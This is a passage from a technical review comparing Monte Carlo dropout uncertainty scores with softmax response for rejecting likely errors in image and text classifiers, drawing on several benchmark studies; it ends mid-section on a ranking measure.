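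They checked the result with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a dataset of forest cover types. Total uncertainty worked best when its loss matched the loss used for evaluation, most clearly when that loss counted errors. It also did better than either of its components. The trees play the same role in the formulas as stochastic passes, but the experiment does not test dropout.

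Mutual information did better on another task, detecting unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used dropout passes to tell CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.830 for the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty and 0.701 for the zero-one version. All three measure disagreement, so these figures do not show how mutual information compares with the average. The task also differs from rejection, because every familiar image is treated as one to keep, even those the network misclassifies.

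### How disagreement can correct a wrong average

Everything so far assumes that the averages are correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that a model's total uncertainty is the best available estimate of its expected loss only when judged by the model's own probabilities. The dropout posterior's flaws are reasons to doubt those probabilities.

Mutual information can therefore outperform the averaged softmax score only where the average is wrong and disagreement between passes reveals the mistake. In the example, rejecting B before A is right only if the prediction on B is wrong more than 45% of the time, although the average implies 17%. This would be the case if the fourth pass were the accurate one, because the prediction on B would then be wrong 65% of the time. Keeping B and C would give a mean error of 0.375, while keeping A and C would still give 0.275.

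Averaging the class probabilities over the passes already accounts for some of the disagreement between them. In a two-class problem, the class probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which we call the logit from here on. The probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so when the logit varies evenly around a high value, the probability falls further on the low side than it rises on the high side, which lowers the average. For two inputs whose mean logit corresponds to a probability of 0.90, the averaged probability is about 0.90 if the logit has a standard deviation of 0.2 over the passes, and about 0.86 if the standard deviation is 1. The averaged softmax score therefore rejects the noisier input first. A separate disagreement score is useful only if this reduction is too small or too large.

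*JUCAL*, a recalibration method for groups of separately trained networks, addresses the case where the reduction is too small. Far from the training data, the networks may disagree more than usual but still not enough, which leaves their average overconfident. Temperature scaling, with its single constant, cannot fix this without also changing the predictions where the networks agree. JUCAL adds a second constant that multiplies each network's distance from the mean logit:

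p̄ = average over m of softmax(((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ)/c₁)

Here fₘ is the logit vector of network m, and f̄ is the mean of those vectors. The constant c₁ adjusts the confidence of every network, and c₂ adjusts how much the networks disagree. JUCAL fits both constants by minimising the log loss on held-out labelled data.

The second constant, c₂, can change the rejection order. Suppose two networks give logits of 3 and 1 on one input, and 1.6 and 1.6 on another. The averaged probabilities are 0.842 and 0.832, so the second input looks slightly riskier. With c₁ at 1 and c₂ at 3, the first pair of logits becomes 5 and −1, and its averaged probability falls to 0.631. The second pair does not change, so the first input now looks much riskier.

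The result is still an averaged softmax score, so it fits Chow's rule, and the labelled data determine how much weight disagreement gets. The same formula would work on dropout passes, but it can only amplify existing differences in spread. In the regression experiments of Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout intervals were almost equally wide everywhere, so multiplying the spread by a constant would not show where training data were missing.

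### Why the scores often agree

Input B is an extreme case. When the passes differ only slightly, the disagreement scores tend to repeat what the average already shows.

In a two-class problem, a small change in the logit changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Squaring this factor gives

variance of p ≈ p²(1 − p)² × variance of the logit

The factor is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If the logit has a standard deviation of 0.5 on every input, the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.045 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99. Rejecting high-variance inputs then rejects those with p near 0.5, exactly as softmax response does.

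The order changes only if the logit noise differs greatly between inputs. For an input at 0.9 to have more predictive variance than one at 0.6, its logit must have a standard deviation 2.7 times as large. For an input at 0.99, the standard deviation must be 24 times as large.

A similar formula holds for mutual information. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, expand it for large training sets and find that in two-class problems it is approximately the variance of p divided by 2p(1 − p), a result they trace to MacKay in 1992. Even for input B, where the passes differ widely, this gives 0.272 nats against an exact value of 0.252. Combining the two formulas gives

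mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) × variance of the logit

For the same logit noise, mutual information is therefore also higher for inputs with predicted probabilities near 0.5, but the effect is weaker. An input at 0.9 needs 1.6 times the logit standard deviation of an input at 0.6 to score higher, and one at 0.99 needs 4.9 times, so mutual information departs from the softmax order more easily than the other disagreement score. Whether this helps depends on whether noisy logits indicate errors.

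The argument holds only if logit noise is roughly equal across inputs, which dropout does not guarantee. In the linear network that Osband and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the output is proportional to its mean. If a classifier's logits behaved the same way, the standard deviation of p would be proportional to the size of the logit times p(1 − p). It would be zero at p = 0.5 and highest near p = 0.82, so a rejection rule based on predictive variance would accept the least certain predictions first.

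With two classes, predictive entropy and the averaged softmax score rank inputs in the same order, whatever the individual passes predict. Both scores depend only on the larger averaged probability, and entropy falls as that probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The Brier version of total uncertainty also gives this order, so a two-class experiment cannot show that one of these three scores rejects better than another.

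With three classes, predictive entropy and the probability of error can rank inputs differently. Average class probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have an entropy of 1.00 nats. Predictive entropy rejects the second input first, although its prediction is wrong 45% of the time and the first input's prediction is wrong 50% of the time. Hofman and colleagues expect little difference between the rankings on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where the uncertainty about an image usually involves only a few classes.

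In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) measured how closely the scores agree in practice. They trained small networks to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and to identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They ran 100 dropout passes per input and compared how the different scores ranked the inputs, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of input pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

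| Task | Standard deviation and mutual information | Standard deviation and predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RNA-binding proteins | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| DNA-binding proteins (simulated) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Cell types | 0.85 | 0.40 |

On the RNA task, the choice of score barely changes the order of rejection. On cell types, the two disagreement scores still give similar orders, but standard deviation and predictive entropy order only about 70% of pairs the same way (tau = 0.40). The dropout network was uncertain about nearly every cell. Its median standard deviation was between 0.14 and 0.22 on the balanced data, even though about 99% of its predictions were correct. The small-noise formula is unreliable when the spread is this wide, which may explain the weaker agreement.

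Rank agreement does not show which score finds more errors where the two differ. In the cell data, the error rate was 6% among the tenth of cells with the highest standard deviation, compared with 1% overall. The standard deviation therefore gives some information about errors, but predictive entropy might have found as many or more.

### Thresholds on the mean and the spread together

A classifier can use both the average of its dropout passes and their disagreement to decide what to reject. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu, 2019) proposed such a rule for two-class problems. The rule plots each input by the mean and standard deviation of its passes, then divides the plane into five regions. It rejects every input in a middle band around a mean of 0.5, because a mean that close to 0.5 gives little reason to choose either class,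 even when the passes agree. On either side of the band, it accepts predictions with a low standard deviation and rejects those with a high one.

Four thresholds define the regions: the two edges of the middle band and a standard deviation limit for each class. The limits are separate because one class may be rarer or noisier than the other. In the earlier example, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and a limit of 0.2 would reject A because its mean falls inside the band, reject B because its standard deviation of 0.28 exceeds the limit, and keep only C.

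Yildirim and colleagues choose the thresholds by mixed-integer programming, a method that finds the exact optimum of problems with yes-or-no decisions. The program minimises the number of errors among the accepted inputs plus a small penalty per rejection, and the user sets the maximum number of rejections. The penalty is so small that rejecting every input would add less to the total than a single error. The solution therefore has as few errors as the limit allows and, among solutions with equally few errors, the fewest rejections.

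The program can ignore the spread by setting both standard-deviation limits above every observed value. On the data used to fit it, the joint rule therefore does at least as well on its own objective as the best middle band alone. This guarantee does not hold on new data, because the two additional thresholds can fit chance patterns in the fitting data. Yildirim and colleagues report higher accuracy on accepted inputs and better rejection on several public datasets.

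The rule also differs from a score because it gives one set of accepted inputs instead of a ranking. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a user would have to solve the program again for each rejection limit, and an input accepted at low coverage might be rejected at higher coverage.

### Does mutual information measure what the model does not know?

The case for rejecting by mutual information depends partly on interpreting it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which some researchers dispute. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that such a measure should have and prove that mutual information lacks several of them.

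One such property is that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance. In a two-class problem, we can represent complete ignorance by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and the other 0.72 bits are expected entropy, which is interpreted as noise in the data. Mutual information reaches 1 bit when half the passes give p = 0 and half give p = 1. This is not complete ignorance, because every pass treats the label as fully determined by the input. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance.

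They also argue that moving all the passes up or down by the same amount should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, but this changes mutual information. Passes at 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.005 nats, while passes at 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.014, nearly three times as much for the same spread. Jain and Bates regard this as an advantage because more data should help if the true outcome is nearly certain and the model's predictions still vary. Wimmer's objection is stronger for rejection, because the second input gets a higher score although its average prediction implies an error rate of 10%, compared with 50% for the first.

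Wimmer and colleagues also criticize predictive entropy for giving complete ignorance and an even split between p = 0 and p = 1 the same total uncertainty. This happens because predictive entropy depends only on the average of the passes, and it seems wrong as a description of the model's knowledge. The criticism matters less for rejection, because both cases imply the same 50% chance of error and a rejection score should treat them alike.

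They also object to the additive split. Before training, a model has no information about the data, so ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale and the parts must add up to the total, aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero at that point, however noisy the data are. The same uncertain model also estimates expected entropy, so epistemic uncertainty distorts that estimate too.

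Their experiments show this distortion. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, using both groups of ten separately trained networks and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The noise in the images does not depend on the number of training examples, but in three of the four cases expected entropy started high and fell as the data grew. Mutual information was mostly low even with very little data. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but mutual information barely changed in most cases. Total uncertainty changed roughly as it should in both experiments. None of these models used dropout, but the same formulas turn dropout passes into scores.

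*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers an explanation. It describes mutual information as an estimate of how much predictive entropy would fall after unlimited new data, and the estimate can be far off because the model has to generate those data itself. The error was large even in very simple models with exact Bayesian inference, and it shrank as the training set grew. Mutual information was a more accurate estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. This could explain its success in active learning, which uses a score to choose the next examples to label rather than to predict which answers are wrong.

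*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. It proves that even properly designed training of individual networks can destroy the epistemic signal in a group of them. For a rejection score, this would mean that agreement between networks is not enough to show that a prediction is safe.

Saran and colleagues used dropout in an experiment that tests whether mutual information measures only epistemic uncertainty. In the simulated DNA task, they swapped half the labels of two of the six proteins. With the labels split evenly, the training data contained no information to distinguish the two, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. The added uncertainty was therefore aleatoric, and mutual information should have stayed low. Instead, its median rose roughly 40-fold and 20-fold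 for these two proteins, and at most about doubled for the other four. Saran and colleagues suggest that the networks had fitted the noisy labels. The epistemic interpretation fails here, but the score would still have been useful for rejection, because the errors were concentrated in these two classes.

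## Experiments on image classifiers

The theory's main prediction is that the averaged softmax score should rank inputs better than mutual information or predictive variance if the averaged class probabilities are roughly right. Experiments on image classifiers can test this. They can also show whether the averaged score outperforms softmax response, which the theory doesn't predict either way.

### An early test of variance alone

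In an early comparison in 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their dropout score was the variance of the predicted class's output, with dropout active in the last fully connected layer.

On the two CIFAR datasets, the risk-coverage curves of the dropout score and softmax response were nearly identical. On ImageNet, softmax response was better, with a selective risk of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the dropout score. Softmax response was also better on ImageNet when a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable. Geifman and El-Yaniv used only softmax response in the rest of their experiments.

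Both scores ranked the same classifier's predictions, so accuracy at full coverage was equal and the gap on ImageNet comes entirely from the ordering. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predictive variance from the last layer is a poor rejection score on ImageNet. But it is weak evidence about MC dropout in general, because Geifman and El-Yaniv did not test the averaged softmax score or apply dropout in earlier layers at test time. The passes also never changed a prediction, so the experiment could not show any gain in accuracy from averaging them.

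The number of classes may explain part of the loss. The small-noise formula gives the same predictive variance at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 when the log-odds are equally noisy. This is not a problem with two classes, because the largest probability is always at least 0.5. With 1,000 classes, a network's best guess may have a probability of only 0.1, and its variance can be as low as that of a prediction at 0.9. A variance score would then accept both, whereas softmax response would reject the one at 0.1. The same problem could arise with 100 classes, yet the two scores tied on CIFAR-100, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

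### Fifty passes on six datasets

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of dropout scores in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares confidence scores from several research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They computed the averaged softmax score, predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information from the same 50 dropout passes per image.

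Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FD-Shifts includes SVHN (photographs of house numbers), iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broader classes) and CAMELYON (microscope images of lymph node tissue, which the classifier labels as tumour or not). Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on all six datasets. Most results are averaged over five training runs, but those for BREEDS are averaged over two and those for CAMELYON over ten.

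The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 on test images from the same source as the training images. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Softmax response | Averaged softmax score | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 7.89 | 7.94 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 7.40 |
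| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 4.91 |

The averaged softmax score beats softmax response on all six datasets, reducing AURC by between 2% on SVHN and 31% on CAMELYON. The smallest differences could be due to chance, particularly on BREEDS, which has two runs, but the direction is the same on every dataset.

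Mutual information did not beat the averaged softmax score on any dataset. The four dropout scores rank the same predictions, so differences in their results come only from the ordering. On CIFAR-100, the error-detection AUROC was 0.875 for the averaged softmax score and 0.841 for mutual information. Mutual information was worse than softmax response on three datasets and tied with it on BREEDS, even though it used 50 passes. Expected entropy, which is supposed to measure only the noise in the data, did better than mutual information on every dataset except iWildCam.

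The results for predictive entropy also agree with the theory. On CAMELYON, the only two-class dataset, predictive entropy had the same AURC as the averaged softmax score, and on CIFAR-100 its AURC was worse by 5.4.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method they took from the literature beat a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They treat MC dropout's averaged softmax score as a softmax baseline too, so this result isn't evidence against MC dropout. It applies to more elaborate scores, including those from networks with an extra output trained to predict their own errors.

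### Better predictions or better ordering

Jaeger and colleagues also report accuracy and error-detection AUROC, which help distinguish gains due to better predictions from gains due to better ordering. In the table, the value before each arrow is for softmax response, and the value after it is for the averaged softmax score. The last column shows whether the network used for softmax response was trained with dropout.

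| Dataset | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC | Dropout training for softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.2% → 77.4% | 0.891 → 0.902 | no |
| BREEDS | 92.7% → 92.4% | 0.938 → 0.943 | no |
| CAMELYON | 94.0% → 95.2% | 0.892 → 0.906 | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% → 75.5% | 0.874 → 0.875 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 94.5% | 0.937 → 0.941 | yes |
| SVHN | 96.1% → 96.1% | 0.929 → 0.930 | yes |

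AUROC rises by between 0.001 and 0.014 on every dataset, so the ordering improves slightly. Accuracy rises on four datasets. On BREEDS it falls slightly while AURC improves, so the AURC gain there must come from better ordering.

On CAMELYON, we can estimate how much of the improvement in AURC comes from accuracy and how much from ordering. Averaging lowers the error rate from 6.0% to 4.8%, a reduction of one fifth. When errors are rare, removing a fifth of them evenly across the ranking lowers selective risk by about a fifth at every coverage, which would reduce AURC from 10.1 to about 8.1. The actual figure is 6.93, so better accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain and better ordering for the rest. By a similar calculation, accuracy accounts for about half of the much smaller gain on CIFAR-10.

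The last column matters because the two scores do not always come from the same kind of network. Jaeger and colleagues always used dropout-trained networks for MC dropout, but for softmax response they used validation images to decide whether to train with dropout. On CAMELYON, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both scores come from dropout-trained networks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the passes fairly well. On the other three datasets, the comparison is between two training methods as well as two scores. It is still useful for choosing a complete system, but the gain of 9.7 on iWildCam is not the effect of running an existing network 50 times.

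In another experiment, the same paper reports softmax response for convolutional networks whose accuracies, 76.0% on iWildCam and 73.3% on CIFAR-100, match those of the dropout-trained networks. Their AURCs were 69.0 and 77.4, compared with 52.6 and 67.0 for the averaged softmax score. If these are the same networks, someone who already has a dropout-trained classifier would gain more from the passes than the main comparison suggests. Part of that gain would only offset the harm done by dropout training, since the networks trained without dropout had lower AURCs of 62.3 and 70.2.

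On CIFAR-100, most of this larger gain comes from higher accuracy. Averaging 50 passes instead of using one deterministic run raises accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, but AUROC only from 0.873 to 0.875. Srivastava and colleagues had found almost no such benefit on MNIST. The approximation used in a deterministic run may be worse for a deeper network on a harder task.

The effect on accuracy can also reverse the ranking of methods. ConfidNet is an additional network trained to estimate the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100 it separated right from wrong predictions better than the averaged softmax score, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875. But its classifier made more errors, and its AURC was worse, at 72.7 against 67.0. Jaeger and colleagues use this case to argue for AURC as the main measure, because a user cares about how many errors remain after rejection.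 AUROC is more relevant to the narrower question of whether dropout passes provide a better ranking, and it shows a small gain.

### Shifted images and the vision transformer's losses

Jaeger and colleagues also tested images that differ from the training data but still belong to the known classes. Some showed new variants of a class, such as tissue from another hospital, animals photographed at other locations or breeds missing from the training set. For the CIFAR datasets, they used images corrupted in 15 ways, such as by adding noise, at five levels of intensity.

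With the convolutional networks, the averaged softmax score beat softmax response on five of these six shifts. The largest relative gain was on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where AURC fell from 93.0 to 81.4. Almost all of this gain came from accuracy, which rose from 72.8% to 75.0%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.865 to 0.866. The exception was CAMELYON, where AURC rose from 143 to 151 on tissue from a different hospital.

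The results were very different for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used in large language models. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet on each dataset. On unshifted images, the averaged softmax score again beat softmax response on five of the six datasets, losing only on iWildCam. Under shift, it did worse than softmax response in every case in the table below. Each arrow again runs from softmax response to the averaged softmax score.

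| Shift | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 62.5 → 304 | 83.4% → 60.5% | 0.786 → 0.644 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 70.6 → 145 | 74.0% → 59.7% | 0.890 → 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 → 18.2 | 93.2% → 89.9% | 0.928 → 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100, new variants | 70.0 → 76.3 | 79.9% → 76.7% | 0.818 → 0.832 |
| BREEDS, new variants | 105 → 108 | 75.9% → 74.1% | 0.782 → 0.795 |

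MC dropout's poor AURC on CAMELYON is mainly due to its classifier, which gets 39.5% of predictions wrong. At error rate r, a perfect ranking, which puts every error below every correct prediction, has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For r = 0.395 this is 0.091, or 91 on the table's scale, so even a perfect ranking would have had a worse AURC than the 62.5 of softmax response. The dropout score also ranked predictions less well than softmax response did, as the AUROC shows.

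The two CAMELYON transformers were also trained differently. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned the MC dropout model with dropout and a learning rate of 0.003, and the softmax response model without dropout and at a rate of 0.001. They chose each learning rate by its AURC on unshifted validation images. Both transformers were 99.6% accurate on unshifted test images, so results on unshifted data gave little indication that one would do so much worse on tissue from another hospital. The loss could come from the learning rate, dropout training or the stochastic forward passes, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

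On CIFAR-100, both scores used the same learning rate and dropout training, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller. Accuracy still fell by about three percentage points under the shift to new variants, and from 77.0% to 72.6% on corrupted images. This suggests that leaving dropout on can itself make a transformer less accurate on shifted images. AUROC, which measures only the ordering, improved slightly on the new variants in CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, even though AURC got worse. Using the dropout passes only to rank the deterministic predictions might avoid the loss of accuracy, but the benchmark does not include that combination.

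### Softmax values that round to one

Softmax response has a numerical weakness that can make MC dropout look better than it is. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a number less than about 0.00000003 below 1 rounds to exactly 1. In a two-class problem, this happens when the logits differ by more than about 17. Inputs with logit differences of 18 and 25 therefore receive the same softmax response, although the network separated the classes more strongly on the second. If one of these tied inputs is misclassified, no threshold can reject it without rejecting all of them.

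Jaeger and colleagues measured how often this happens and what it costs. In 32-bit precision, the convolutional networks lost very little. The transformers, which are more confident, lost much more:

| Transformer trained on | Share of values rounded to 1 | AURC × 1,000, 32-bit | AURC × 1,000, 64-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 3.48 | 0.95 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
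| BREEDS | 53% | 4.56 | 1.89 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | 47% | 8.76 | 5.48 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

The classifier and its predictions are the same at either precision, but on CIFAR-10, rounding accounted for more than 70% of the AURC measured in 32-bit precision.

Averaging over dropout passes avoids some of these ties. If 49 passes return exactly 1 and one returns 0.999, the average is 0.99998, which a 32-bit number can distinguish from 1. MC dropout can therefore appear to add information that the single pass already had before rounding. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's averaged softmax score has an AURC of 0.86. This looks like a fourfold improvement over softmax response in 32-bit precision, but the improvement is about 10% when softmax response is computed in 64-bit precision.

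Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit precision in their benchmark, so rounding does not explain the gains reported above. They recommend either converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax or dividing them by a temperature first. Summing the probabilities of every class except the predicted one and rejecting the inputs with the largest sums also works, because computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one. Each of these methods takes far less computation than 50 passes. Saving logits in 16-bit precision reduced the CIFAR-10 transformer's AUROC to 0.693 and also hurt the convolutional networks, raising the AURC on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 to 8.35.

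### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared MC dropout with a wider range of methods. They tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. For each method on ImageNet, they started from the same pretrained convolutional network, a ResNet-50, and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They tuned each method separately and repeated the final training with five random seeds. The baseline, an ordinary network with one deterministic pass, was 78.5% accurate.

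For methods that produce several predictions per image, such as MC dropout, they computed up to 14 scores and reported the best one for each task. The scores included the largest averaged probability, several entropies, mutual information and the variance of the probabilities or logits. This procedure favours MC dropout over the baseline, since a practitioner who has to choose a score in advance might not pick the best one.

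Even so, most methods had an error-detection AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's. The clear exceptions were two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities. They detected errors considerably better but made more of them, and Mucsányi and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when the methods were required to have similar accuracy. MC dropout did not stand out from the rest, and newer methods did not outperform it. On CIFAR-10, most methods were within 0.02 of the baseline, although methods that use several predictions tended to do better than those that need less computation.

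The results were similar when Mucsányi and colleagues averaged accuracy over all coverages, which is one minus the AURC. Every method except one scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the baseline. They describe this task as saturated and report that their results agree with those of Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), who studied 523 ImageNet classifiers. That benchmark compared architectures, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the method.

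"Saturated" here means that current methods score about the same in this experiment, and that MC dropout does not score much higher even with many passes. The scores are still short of perfect. For a classifier with 78.5% accuracy, a random ranking would average 0.785 and a perfect one 0.975, so a result of 0.91 is about two thirds of the way from random to perfect. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close because some photographs are ambiguous.

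MC dropout took about 35 times as long as the baseline to process a batch of ImageNet images (2.12 seconds versus 0.061 seconds).

Mucsányi and colleagues also measured how closely each method's aleatoric and epistemic scores agree. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank all inputs the same way and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation between expected entropy and mutual information was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including MC dropout. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. We would expect this agreement from the small-noise formulas, and it limits how much a disagreement score can add to the average.

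Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also less common in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the methods' epistemic scores with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images. The correlation was at most 0.45, so the data alone do not explain values of 0.78 or more. Adding corrupted images, which should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty, hardly lowered those values.

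They also tested whether more training data reduces only the epistemic score. They trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the scores over the test images. For MC dropout, mutual information, the epistemic score, fell from 0.103 to 0.046 to 0.037, as it should. But expected entropy also fell, from 0.209 to 0.104 to 0.055, although more training images cannot make the test images less ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in models without dropout.

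Results on CIFAR-10 predicted results on ImageNet poorly. When Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of method and score by error-detection AUROC, the correlation between the rankings on the two datasets was only 0.515. On ImageNet, the most severe corruptions reduced MC dropout's accuracy to below 25% but left its error-detection AUROC almost constant, whereas on CIFAR-10 AUROC fell along with accuracy. Nearly all the other methods showed the same pattern, so the stable AUROC on ImageNet is not a benefit of the dropout passes. These differences make it risky to draw conclusions about large classifiers from the many dropout studies that use only CIFAR-10.

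### Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors

Researchers often evaluate uncertainty scores by how well they separate images like the training data from images of another kind, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Although this task and rejection both involve flagging doubtful inputs, a score that does well at detection may not work well for rejection in a selective classifier. The detection labels record whether an image is unfamiliar, not whether the classifier's prediction is wrong.

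Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs of apes and bears receives ten images. Seven are familiar photographs, and it gets five right and two wrong. Two are blurred photographs of bears, which it also gets right. The last shows a house number, so any answer is wrong. The table gives the AUROC of two idealised scores. Each score detects one distinction and otherwise orders the images at random.

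| Score | Detecting unfamiliar images | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the three unfamiliar images last | 1.000 | 0.524 |
| Puts the three wrong predictions last | 0.524 | 1.000 |

Each score is perfect at one task and little better than chance at the other. The score for unfamiliar images rejects two correct predictions on blurred bears and cannot detect the two errors on familiar photographs.

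Jaeger and colleagues add that it is often unclear what counts as unfamiliar. A breed of ape missing from the training set is new in one sense, but a good classifier should still recognise it as an ape. The two tasks are most alike when an image belongs to none of the known classes, because any prediction is then wrong.

The Mahalanobis method illustrates the difference. It measures how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from the average representation of each class, taking into account how the representations vary. In FD-Shifts, with the transformer trained on house numbers, this method separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.981 for softmax response. On unshifted CAMELYON images, where the task was to find errors, its AUROC was 0.779, compared with 0.981 for softmax response.

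Mucsányi and colleagues found the same contrast on ImageNet. They mixed clean images with moderately corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which they had trained on that type of corruption, was the best at telling the two apart, but it was the only method that failed to separate right from wrong predictions on clean images. The corruption lowered the network's accuracy by 27%, so the network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly, and a perfect corruption detector would have rejected all of those correct answers.

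Unfamiliar images should be the best case for mutual information. Hofman and colleagues compared only disagreement scores for detecting them, but FD-Shifts also includes the averaged softmax score on the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. In tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues count every image from an unknown class as an error and leave out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

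With the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.904 on house numbers, while the averaged softmax score had 0.943 and softmax response had 0.958. Mutual information ranked last of the 12 scores tested, both with and without the misclassified familiar images. Expected entropy, the supposedly aleatoric score, reached 0.962.

Most of the images in this test have no right answer, and only 24.6% of the inputs are CIFAR-10 images that the classifier gets right. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have an AURC of about 409 on the scale of 1,000. Softmax response had an AURC of 429, about 20 above a perfect ranking, while mutual information had 453, about 44 above it.

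Mutual information did better with the network trained on CIFAR-100. Its AURC was 535 on house numbers, compared with 546 for the averaged softmax score, and 302 on TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, compared with 318. But softmax response, which needs only one pass, had an AURC of 533 on house numbers. On TinyImageNet, the largest logit from a single pass did much better than either dropout score, with an AURC of 270.

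Jaeger and colleagues predicted that mutual information would do well on new classes and that expected entropy would do well on familiar ones. Expected entropy was generally better on familiar images, but mutual information had no matching advantage on unfamiliar ones. In the ImageNet experiments of Mucsányi and colleagues, the disagreement scores from MC dropout were about as good as its other scores at detecting mild corruption, but did worse than them as the corruption became more severe.

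## Repeated trials on text classifiers

On images, averaging dropout passes improved the rejection order slightly, and measuring the disagreement between passes usually did worse. Gains this small could come from a lucky training run, so a proper test has to train many networks. Gu and Hopkins (2023) trained many text classifiers in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. Of the careful studies, theirs is the most favourable to MC dropout.

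Gu and Hopkins fine-tuned BERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text, on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Five tasks have two classes and one has three. For each task, they trained ten networks from different random seeds on half the training data and kept the other half for tuning.

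For each test input, the network chose a class with dropout off. Gu and Hopkins then ran 30 passes with dropout on and recorded the probability of that class each time. They tested two scores, the mean of the 30 probabilities and their variance, treating low variance as high confidence. The passes never change the predicted class, so dropout can do better here only by improving how the inputs are ranked by confidence.

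### Refinement and the 60 trials

To compare rankings, Gu and Hopkins pair every correct prediction with every wrong one. If c of n predictions are correct, there are c(n − c) pairs. A pair is misranked if the wrong prediction has the higher confidence. Their measure, which they call refinement, is

refinement = 1 − (misranked pairs) / (c(n − c))

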